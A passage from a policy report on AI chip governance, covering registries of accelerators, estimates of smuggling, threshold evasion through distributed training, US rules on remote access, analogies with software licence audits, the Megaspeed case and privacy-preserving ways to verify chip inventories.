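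The annual medians do not add up exactly to the two-year figures, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians. Epoch AI's estimates exceed the others by a wider margin when measured in H100-equivalents than in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer, faster models.

Some of the estimates share a source, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS, so a CNAS error in the number of sellers could affect all three. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is more independent, but it depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes this share is about 25%, with a plausible range of 10–80%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had correctly identified 150,000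 smuggled chips, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

No one has a good way to choose between those rates. On 3 December, senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive on how many chips had been diverted, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) describes questions that remain unanswered. A registry with regular location checks would help by providing a count of the exported chips that stopped responding, so the number would not have to be inferred from the smugglers who were caught.

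### Chips that a new registry would miss

Chips sold before a registry began would be the hardest to trace. Their makers know the first buyers, but many of the chips will have changed hands since. Public estimates are also sparser for older chips. Epoch AI's sales data begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. The registry's keeper could get some of these chips registered by making registration a condition of repairs, software support and legal resale, but someone hiding a chip could do without all three.

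Chips from makers outside the registry are currently a smaller problem. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, puts Huawei at 132,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the total from the five largest designers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even a small share may matter for a treaty, though, because 132,000 H100-equivalents is enough for more than 8,000 clusters of 16, the draft treaty's threshold.

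Registering consumer GPUs, the graphics cards in gaming computers, would be impractical because millions of people own them, most of whom have nothing to do with AI development. These cards are also poorly suited to training large models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, has 24 GB of memory, so it would take 54 of them to match the memory of 16 H100s, and the connections between them would be much slower. A registry could reasonably leave out individual cards but require a report from anyone who assembled enough of them to exceed the computing threshold.

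### Training spread over many small sites

A developer trying to avoid registration might not need a hidden data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models a developer who splits a training run among many small sites, each below the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The sites use ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. Sixteen H100s need about 16 kilowatts by Scher and Thiergart's rule of thumb, far too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity records.

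This works because each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others. The paper calculates the useful computing power as:

*C*<sub>local</sub> = *C*<sub>throughput</sub> × η

Here *C*<sub>throughput</sub> is the number of operations the chips perform, and η is the fraction that is useful compared with training in one place. Most of the loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. With 34 sites, η is about 0.37, so the chips must perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match 10²⁵ in a single data centre. The limited memory at each site also forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than ideal, which reduces the value of the result to the equivalent of about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

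The paper's cheapest configurations, with up to about two years for training, are as follows.

| Training operations | Comparable threshold or model | Small sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | Safety duties in the EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

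The estimates in the lower rows are less certain. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the experiments behind the main efficiency factors used at most 16 copies of the model. The paper extrapolates to up to 250 times as many copies, and assumes that the developer can find enough good training data and avoid detection throughout. But the result for the treaty requires only two sites and about twice the operations of the largest published run, so the treaty's threshold looks vulnerable even if the estimates for larger runs are too optimistic.

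A limit on memory would close part of the gap. Fifty older A100s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, over three times as much as 16 H100s. The paper recommends that registration also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory. This would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and add roughly 50% to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

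More sites require more purchases, leases and technicians, which creates more chances for someone to talk. The paper rates whistleblower programmes and a registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers. Against states, it rates the registry as moderately effective and whistleblowers as weak. It rates internet monitoring very low against both, because the training traffic is encrypted and can use less bandwidth than an average American household has.

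The paper notes that many chips already in use lack the firmware to respond to location checks. As long as those chips remain useful, the inventory's keeper would have to rely on purchase records, informants and inspections to find them.

### Combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate goal from checking declared ones. They propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a failure in one does not defeat the rest. They include satellite images and public information only as supplements because these are less robust.

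Some layers are more useful than others for finding undeclared sites. A power sensor has to be attached to equipment inspectors already know about, and a smuggler can stop a chip from reporting its location by keeping it offline. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence can lead inspectors to a building that is on no list. These three layers are also the most ready for use, although Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear.

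Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three fail whenever a site is in a closed country with loyal staff, the second and third may barely improve the odds. The chipmaker's ledger, two countries' customs records and a disgruntled driver are separate sources of evidence about a smuggler in Malaysia. But a state that makes its own chips could control the factory's ledger, the customs office, the electricity company and the staff, leaving other governments to depend mostly on satellites, defectors and spies.

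## Who holds the chips and who uses them

Even if inspectors found every hidden site, a chip registry would not show who was training AI models on the chips. When a cloud company rents out chips, their owner and holder may not know what the chips are computing, and the customer who does know may be in another country.

### The companies behind one rack

Suppose a bank in Tokyo buys 1,000 H100s and leases them to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company installs them in Johor, Malaysia, in a building run by a data-centre firm, and rents them to an AI developer in Jakarta, which trains a model on them over the internet.

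| Role | Company | What it controls | What it could tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Bank | Legal title | What it bought and who leases it |
| Holder | Data-centre firm | The building, its doors and its power | Which racks are there and how much power they draw |
| Cloud operator | Cloud company | Administrator access to the servers | Which customer has which servers |
| Tenant | AI developer | The programs on the chips | What it is training |

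A reseller rents computing capacity in bulk and sells it on, often without owning or handling any chips. If a reseller in Dubai stood between the cloud company and the developer, the cloud company's records would name only the reseller.

The bank probably knows the least about the chips. They cost about $34 million, at $34,000 each, but the bank's main concern is whether the lease payments arrive, and it may never send anyone to Johor.

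The holder is harder to identify when a cloud company leases space in another firm's data centre. The data-centre firm guards the building, but the cloud company's technicians may have the only keys to the cage around the racks, so either could be responsible if a chip disappears. The data-centre firm is still the sensible holder to register, because an inspector needs it to grant access to the building. The registry could easily add a field for the cloud company, since these leases usually last for years. A field for the customer using the chips would be much harder to maintain, because customers can rent chips by the hour.

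### What a perfectly accurate registry would show

A perfectly accurate registry would list all 1,000 chips by identifier, place them in Johor, and name the bank and the data-centre firm. An export control official could confirm that nobody had smuggled the chips into China.

The official would not learn that the developer existed. The registry also would not show whether the chips were busy, or whether the same developer was renting another 3,000 in Thailand. A regulator overseeing AI developers would need to add up each one's computing power across every site it uses. A site with 10,000 chips might look alarming in the registry but serve hundreds of small customers, none of whom could train a very capable model.

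To find the developer, a regulator would have to ask the data-centre firm in Malaysia who leases its space, then ask the cloud company in Singapore who rents its servers. A regulator from another country might need help from both governments. The cloud company would name a company in Jakarta, and the regulator would then have to check ownership records to find out whether that company's parent was in, say, Shenzhen.

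### How software licensing moved from copies to use

Software vendors faced a similar problem when customers moved programs from desktop computers to shared servers. One copy could serve few or many people, so counting copies no longer showed how much a customer used the product. Many vendors began to charge by user, processor capacity or consumption.

Part 4 of the ISO/IEC 19770 series, published in 2017, supports this kind of licence. It defines a resource utilisation measurement, a standard file that records how much of a resource an IT asset used over a given period. The resource might be processor time, storage or the number of people logged in. The common format lets one tool read measurements from many vendors' products. But a correctly structured file can still contain false numbers, as with the identification tags in Part 2.

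IBM's sub-capacity licensing is a well-known commercial example. IBM prices many server products in processor value units (PVUs) and assigns a set number of units to each processor core. Suppose a database program runs on a virtual machine with eight cores, on a physical server with 32 cores rated at 70 PVUs each. Full-capacity licensing requires the customer to hold entitlements for all 32 cores, or 2,240 PVUs, while sub-capacity licensing requires them only for the eight cores available to the program, or 560 PVUs.

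To qualify for the lower figure, the customer normally has to install the IBM License Metric Tool, produce a report at least every quarter and keep the reports for two years. The tool regularly records how much processor capacity each product could use, and the customer pays for the highest level in the period. If the customer doesn't run the tool, IBM can charge for the whole server.

A regulator of chip use could borrow that default. If a cloud company could not show who had rented its chips, the regulator could treat all the chips as rented to the most restricted kind of customer. The company would have a reason to keep good records, even though it controlled the system that produced them. IBM's customers also control the machines that run its tool, so IBM still needs the right to audit those customers.

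Sub-capacity licensing is based on the processor capacity available to a program, so a program that sits idle on eight cores all quarter needs as many entitlements as one that runs on them day and night. This is a reasonable simplification for billing. In AI oversight, however, the difference between available capacity and actual use can be very large, because the amount of training depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are.

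### Three ways to measure the use of chips

| Evidence | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Who rented how many chips, and when | Cloud companies could use them now | Resellers and shell companies |
| Job logs | How long each job ran and on how many chips | Common in shared clusters, but not standardised for regulators | The operator or tenant can edit them |
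| On-chip metering | How much work each chip did | Research proposals | Needs secure hardware, and does not identify the user |

Cloud companies already keep customer records for billing. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which regulators adapted from banking, also establish who a customer really is and who owns it. The United States already uses these checks in some chip licences. BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), require the company receiving the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain this screening from the recipient, which makes them partly responsible for another company's checks.

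A cloud company can check a passport or a company registration fairly quickly, but tracing a chain of shareholders through several countries takes longer and may fail. It also knows only what customers rent from it. If the Jakarta developer rented 500 chips from each of three cloud companies, all three could keep perfect records without knowing that it had 1,500. A regulator would have to combine the records, which the cloud companies would consider commercially sensitive.

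Job logs come from the scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips in a shared cluster. A typical entry records the user's account, the number of chips, and the start and end times. But many large customers rent whole servers and run their own schedulers, so the cloud company knows that they have the servers, but only the customers have the job logs.

A registry would be useful here because it would give the total that the logs should explain. Over a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose that the Johor site now has several customers and its cloud company accounts for the month as follows:

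| | Chip-hours |
|---|---:|
| Jakarta developer | 540,000 |
| Other customers | 86,400 |
| Repair | 28,800 |
| Idle | 36,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **28,800** |
| **Total** | **720,000** |

The unexplained hours amount to 40 chips running all month for a customer who appears in no record. Without an independent count of the chips, the cloud company could leave those 40 out of both the inventory and the logs, and its figures would balance. It could also list the hours as idle. An idle chip draws far less power than one training a model, so a regulator would want to compare the logs with power readings.

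With on-chip metering, each accelerator would count its operations or busy hours and sign the total with its secret key, much as it signs an attestation report. Shavit's plan for verifying training rules goes further by having chips occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory for inspectors to examine later. Accelerators already have activity counters, which operators use to find idle chips, but those readings normally pass through software that the operator controls, as they do in Fleet Intelligence. No chipmaker is publicly known to sell an accelerator with a usage meter designed to resist tampering by the chip's holder.

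Even a secure meter could not identify the tenant, because a chip performs the same multiplications whoever is paying. A regulator would have to match the meter's total to a customer record, so a tenant could still evade the check by renting through a shell company.

### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American export controls largely ignored who rented a chip. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, even outside China (Hogan Lovells, *BIS’s new enforcement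 guidance clarifies license requirement*), but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts that option. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier may not be protected by failing to ask.

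The licence requirement applies to the supply of the chips. Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing, but not entirely reversing, BIS's old position on cloud computing. BIS describes the rule as covering overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio appears to fall outside it. This gap is notable because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about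 760 H100s, or just over four GB200 NVL72 racks.

Like IBM's sub-capacity licensing, this threshold measures available capacity. The draft treaty assumes that 16 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. At that speed, a customer with 700 H100s would stay below the threshold but could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A customer who rented 800 H100s for a four-hour test would exceed the threshold while performing nearly 4,000 times fewer operations.

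The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. They could give BIS the start of a registry of American-owned chips in the five countries, whereas earlier American reporting rules would have covered large clusters.

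This exemption does not cover remote access. An American cloud company could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence for that destination, but its supplier would still need a licence if the supplier knew the chips would give a Chinese developer significant computing power.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
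| 21 December 2026 | Qualifying shipments already on their way must be complete |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving covered customers above the threshold need a licence to continue |

### Applying the rule to the bank's chips

If the Jakarta developer's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the arrangement in Johor needs a licence, because 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. This applies even though the chips arrived before the developer became a customer, because the rule also covers later changes of use. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule can bind a company that took no part in the original sale.

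It is less clear which company should apply. For a later change of use, BIS places the duty on the owner, the data centre's operator "or other party making the transfer", which could mean the bank, the data-centre firm or the cloud company. A regulator working from the registry would contact the first two, but only the cloud company has the customer's name.

The developer might try to avoid the rule by renting 700 chips in Johor and another 700 in Thailand. BIS anticipated this, and adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one cloud company ran both sites this way, the total would be 1,400 chips and the supplier would need a licence. If two unrelated companies ran them, the sites would presumably count separately. The developer could still connect them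 over the internet for a single training run, and neither cloud company would necessarily know about the other.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat, but the exemption makes compliance with the rule harder to verify. The Shenzhen parent could say it was renting the chips for product recommendations, then use them to train a language model. Even with an accurate inventory and customer record, a regulator would need job logs or other evidence of what the chips were computing to disprove the claim.

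### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step" in the statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

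Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites key subjects for industry comments. It also objects to the rule's "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely were legal. The dispute matters for companies such as Megaspeed, which is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Such sales were not illegal before the rule, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). If so, a Chinese company could lawfully have used any chips that Megaspeed kept outside China.

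Garekar expects that every data centre in Singapore will have to audit its clients' direct and indirect ownership. She also describes a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring in chips more easily than local companies. Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*) and said it was exploring ways to keep chips available to legitimate companies there.

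Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with US chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects dependent on Chinese demand are now at risk. Those projects' operators have a strong commercial reason not to check closely who owns a customer. BIS has tried to counter this by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

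The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This suggests cloud companies are taking the rule seriously, although some of the delayed business may resume once they obtain licences. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and use overseas chips mainly to run them. American regulators would then find it harder to observe the training, because they can demand customer records far more easily from a supplier in Malaysia than from one in China.

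## Whether the comparison with licence audits holds

Software vendors have audited their customers for decades, usually without sending anyone to look at every machine. The argument that a chip registry could rely on the same kind of check has no standard published form, but it would need at least five premises:

1. The party being counted wants a correct count.
2. The checker has a right to look.
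3. The discovery tool answers to someone independent.
4. Disclosure costs the holder little.
5. The parties can put a discrepancy right afterwards.

Not all of these are true even of software, so the comparison might survive the failure of one or two.

### How a licence audit works

A vendor's right to audit comes from the contract. Oracle's standard terms, for example, have long let it audit a customer on 45 days' written notice and obliged the customer to give reasonable help. Microsoft's volume licensing terms require at least 30 days' notice and an independent auditor who must keep the customer's information confidential.

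A licence audit usually begins with a letter naming the products to be audited. The two sides agree which subsidiaries to include, and the customer runs the vendor's scripts, or its own discovery tool, on its own machines. The customer sends back the results with a declaration of its servers and users. The vendor compares these with its sales records and drafts a list of shortfalls, and the customer disputes any entries it thinks are wrong. An auditor may watch some of the scripts run, but the customer reports most of the evidence itself.

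Most audits that find a shortfall end in a purchase. If the engineering program in the earlier example costs $2,000 a copy, the firm that was 88 entitlements short would owe $176,000. Under Microsoft's terms, a customer whose unlicensed use reaches 5% pays the cost of the audit and 125% of the licence price, which would make the bill $220,000 plus the auditor's fee. Vendors often reduce the bill if the customer signs a larger new contract.

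When an audit leads to a lawsuit, the two sides may agree on what is installed but disagree about what counts under the contract. In 2017, the English High Court ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP extra fees because its sales staff and customers had reached SAP's database through another company's software. SAP had claimed about £54.5 million. Mars, the confectionery company, sued Oracle in 2015 over how far an audit could extend, and said it had already handed over 233,089 pages of documents. Mars dropped the case within months, before any court settled the question.

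A dispute between the US Navy and Bitmanagement, a German software company, is closer to a chip case. The Navy installed a 3D graphics program on more than 400,000 computers, far more than it had licences for. Bitmanagement had accepted this on the understanding that tracking software would limit how many people used the graphics program at once. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the Navy had infringed the copyright by failing to use the tracker. The eventual award was only $154,400, based on an estimate of how many people had used the graphics program.

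### Whether the holder wants a correct count

A software customer generally wants an accurate count for itself but would often prefer the vendor to see a low one. Audits still work reasonably well because many licence shortfalls come from carelessness, and the staff who run the scripts gain little by hiding a shortfall.

An honest chip holder may have even better reasons to count its inventory. Each lost accelerator is worth tens of thousands of dollars, and many cloud companies borrow against their chips, so their lenders also want to know that the chips exist. The Tokyo bank that leased out 1,000 H100s would lose about $34 million of property if they disappeared. A registry operator could probably use some of the counts that lenders and insurers already require.

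None of this applies to a company that bought its chips to divert them. Such a company needs to keep an accurate count privately while reporting a false one. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export compliance audits, points out that end-use certificates are essentially self-declarations, and that people who intend to evade the rules will not admit it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers.

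A regulator could respond by making repairs, resale and future shipments depend on a clean record. That should influence a cloud company that expects to buy new accelerators every year, but it would have little effect on a shell company whose owners plan to place one order and disappear.

### Whether the checker has a right to look

A contract binds only the companies that signed it. This is rarely a problem for a software vendor, because a customer normally accepts the terms before using the program. But accelerators can be resold several times, and Nvidia may have no contract with the last buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Avellar explains that Nvidia and the server builders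 are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

American law reaches further than Nvidia's contracts, because foreign resellers remain subject to US export rules and BIS can fine them on its own authority. But BIS may need a foreign government's cooperation to read a reseller's stock records or enter its building, and Avellar notes that its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Export filings show BIS how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many it still has.

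Governments can create the missing audit right in advance, much as software vendors do. Data centres that BIS has approved as "validated end users", which can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A similar condition in every export licence would act as an audit clause. Each seller would have to impose the condition on the next buyer, because if one left it out, later buyers would not be bound.

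A chip holder might still refuse to cooperate. If a software customer will not pay for what it uses, the vendor can end its licence and ask a court to stop it using the program. Nvidia had a weaker remedy when it checked shipments to Megaspeed. Huang testified that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at all the boxes", and that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. This may have deprived Megaspeed of future chips, but Nvidia still did not know what was in the boxes.

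Baker and colleagues suggest that an international agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself. Verifiers could also presume that a party that refused had broken the main rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A regulator that adopted this approach could act against a company like Megaspeed without first proving that any chips were missing.

The licence-audit model would be harder to apply to a powerful state. A vendor can sue a customer who withdraws consent to an audit, but no court can force a nuclear-armed state to open a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, since they need little new technology, but acknowledge that getting access may be politically difficult. They add that if AI chips were concentrated in fewer countries, fewer governments would have to consent.

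### Who should run the discovery tool

Licence audits do not fully meet the independence requirement, because the customer usually runs the tool. This is offset by the vendor's role, since the vendor supplies the scripts, checks the results against its own sales records, and has a financial motive to find a shortfall. The keeper of a chip registry could choose among four operators to run the tool.

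| Operator | Main advantage | Why it might miss a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Already has access and tools | Has the most to lose from a bad result |
| Chip maker | Has sales records and controls the keys | Wants to keep its customers |
| Government | Can demand answers and punish lies | Has few inspectors, and other countries may exclude them |
| Accredited auditor | Can hire more staff as the number of chips grows | May depend on fees from the companies it checks |

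Megaspeed's case shows the problem with letting a chip holder arrange its own check. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could be useful, because a good law firm would risk its reputation by signing a false report. But Megaspeed chose the firm and presumably pays it. A regulator would also need to know whether the lawyers could enter any warehouse they wanted.

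Nvidia has the best technical means of checking chip inventories but, unlike a software vendor, may lose a customer when it finds a discrepancy. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks on Megaspeed had found everything where it should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Bloomberg later found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

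Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) attributes the same date to US authorities. But Stanciuc relays Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. Stopping sales did not keep these chips from Megaspeed, though they might have left Nvidia before June or come through another seller.

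Auditors normally have to declare personal ties to the companies they check. Huang told senators that he had not informed Nvidia's board of his relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, though he denied giving her sensitive information. Nvidia has also been slow to acknowledge smuggling publicly. A June 2026 letter to the company, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), contrasted Huang's earlier claim that there was no evidence of diversion with Justice Department cases involving $160 million of chips and $510 million of servers.

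Nvidia has reasons to check honestly, including the threat of prosecution and its need for the US government's permission to sell abroad. A sensible compromise would be for Nvidia to run the tool but send every raw result to BIS as it arrived. BIS could then compare the results with import records without relying on Nvidia's summary.

A government inspector has no sale to protect, but BIS has very few inspectors. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods. Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit also found that regulators did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up.

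### The IAPS proposal for export auditors

IAPS proposes that BIS accredit private auditors to do most of the checking. An importer would have to hire one as a condition of its export licence or of a licence exemption. The auditor would visit data centres at random, check the number of servers and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor who did not carry it out.

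Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 a visit. Even at $10,000 a visit, the total would be only $8.40 per chip per year. Grunewald also estimates that BIS would need between six and 14 full-time staff to run the programme, but calls the staffing estimates highly uncertain.

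The detection rate depends on how thorough each visit is. A 95% detection rate within six months would require about a 39% chance each month of a visit to a typical chip's site, and each visit would have to reveal the missing chip. If 2% of the chips at a site were dummies and the auditor tested 20 at random, the chance of testing a dummy would be only about one in three. Visits cost so little compared with the chips that BIS could reasonably demand larger samples.

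A more serious problem is that the importer would choose and pay its auditor. An importer with something to hide would look for a lenient one, and a strict auditor might lose business. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. They assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions.

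BIS could copy all three measures by collecting a fee for each imported chip, assigning the auditors itself and revisiting some of their sites. It should also be wary of letting manufacturers apply to become auditors, as the IAPS proposal would. If the government accredited Nvidia to audit its own customers, the conflict of interest would return.

Evidence from clothing factories suggests that BIS should keep some inspectors of its own. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers, and found that in-house auditors produced higher-quality audits and recorded more violations. Nvidia would be checking its customers, not its suppliers, so the result supports in-house inspectors at BIS more than at Nvidia.

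### What disclosure could cost

In a licence audit, a vendor may learn which of its rivals' products a customer uses. Most companies accept this if the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement. Chip holders have more to lose. A competitor could learn from a developer's delivery records how large a model the developer will be able to train next year, and from a rack map how the developer connects its chips. A cloud company might also reveal its customers' plans.

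The largest sites have already lost some of this secrecy, because Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images. A central list would add thousands of smaller sites and put them all in one file. A thief could use it to find valuable crates, and a hostile state to choose targets. If each holder kept its own records, an attacker would have to break into many companies to learn as much.

Foreign governments may fear whoever checks their chips more than thieves. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. CSIS compares such worries to the backlash in the 1990s against the Clipper chip, an American encryption device that gave the government a way to read private messages. European and Asian companies responded by selling alternatives they promoted as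 more private.

CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip exposed the content of messages, whereas ping-based location verification reveals only a chip's approximate position. It argues that Nvidia already collects more revealing data, such as power use, and that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That assurance looks weaker after the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user. A prudent foreign government would assume that the department might use this power.

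Military facilities are harder still to inventory. Even CISA exempts national security systems from its discovery rules for American agencies, so a defence ministry is very unlikely to give a foreign inspector a list of the accelerators on its bases. However, an exemption would let a government move a forbidden cluster onto a military base. States could compromise by recording each chip as it entered military use and counting it towards an agreed national limit, without recording where it went. The limit would cap how many chips a government could hide under the exemption, provided that the chips were already in the registry.

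### Ways to reveal less

A holder could declare its chip inventory to the regulator without revealing the contents, then disclose individual entries only when challenged. It would add a long random number to each entry, hash the result, and hand over only the hashes. If the regulator later asked about one chip, the holder would reveal that entry and its random number, and the regulator would recompute the hash to check that the entry had not changed. Without the random numbers, the regulator could guess likely combinations of serial number and address and test them against the hashes.

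The holder can also combine the hashes in pairs and repeat this with the results until one hash remains. That hash commits the holder to the whole list. To prove that one entry belongs to a list of 100,000, the holder reveals only that entry and 17 hashes. An inspector who opened 598 entries, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a 0.5% shortfall, would see about 0.6% of the list. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar escrow for nuclear weapons declarations.

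A holder can still leave a chip out of a sealed inventory, but sealing makes it harder to fix the omission later. If an inspector found an unfamiliar chip in a warehouse, the holder would have to unseal an existing entry for it and could not add a new one.

A tool inside the data centre could reveal even less by checking every chip and reporting only totals. It would have to match individual identifiers and give separate totals for matched, missing and unregistered chips, so that extra chips could not offset missing ones. Tools at different sites could also catch a chip that appeared at two of them by exchanging coded identifiers that the regulator could not decode.

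Such a tool has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The holder would fear that it might leak secrets, and the regulator would fear that the holder had altered it. For the related task of monitoring how chips are used, Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have vetted, but say that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure. A simple counting tool should be easier to vet, because it does not need access to the models or data.

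Arms control inspectors handle physical secrets through managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive things if it can still answer the inspector's question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a state facing a surprise "challenge inspection" to cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they select at random. New START, the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, let the host cover the warheads on a missile as long as inspectors could still count them. A data centre could similarly hide its network cables while an inspector sent a challenge to the chips in a randomly selected rack.

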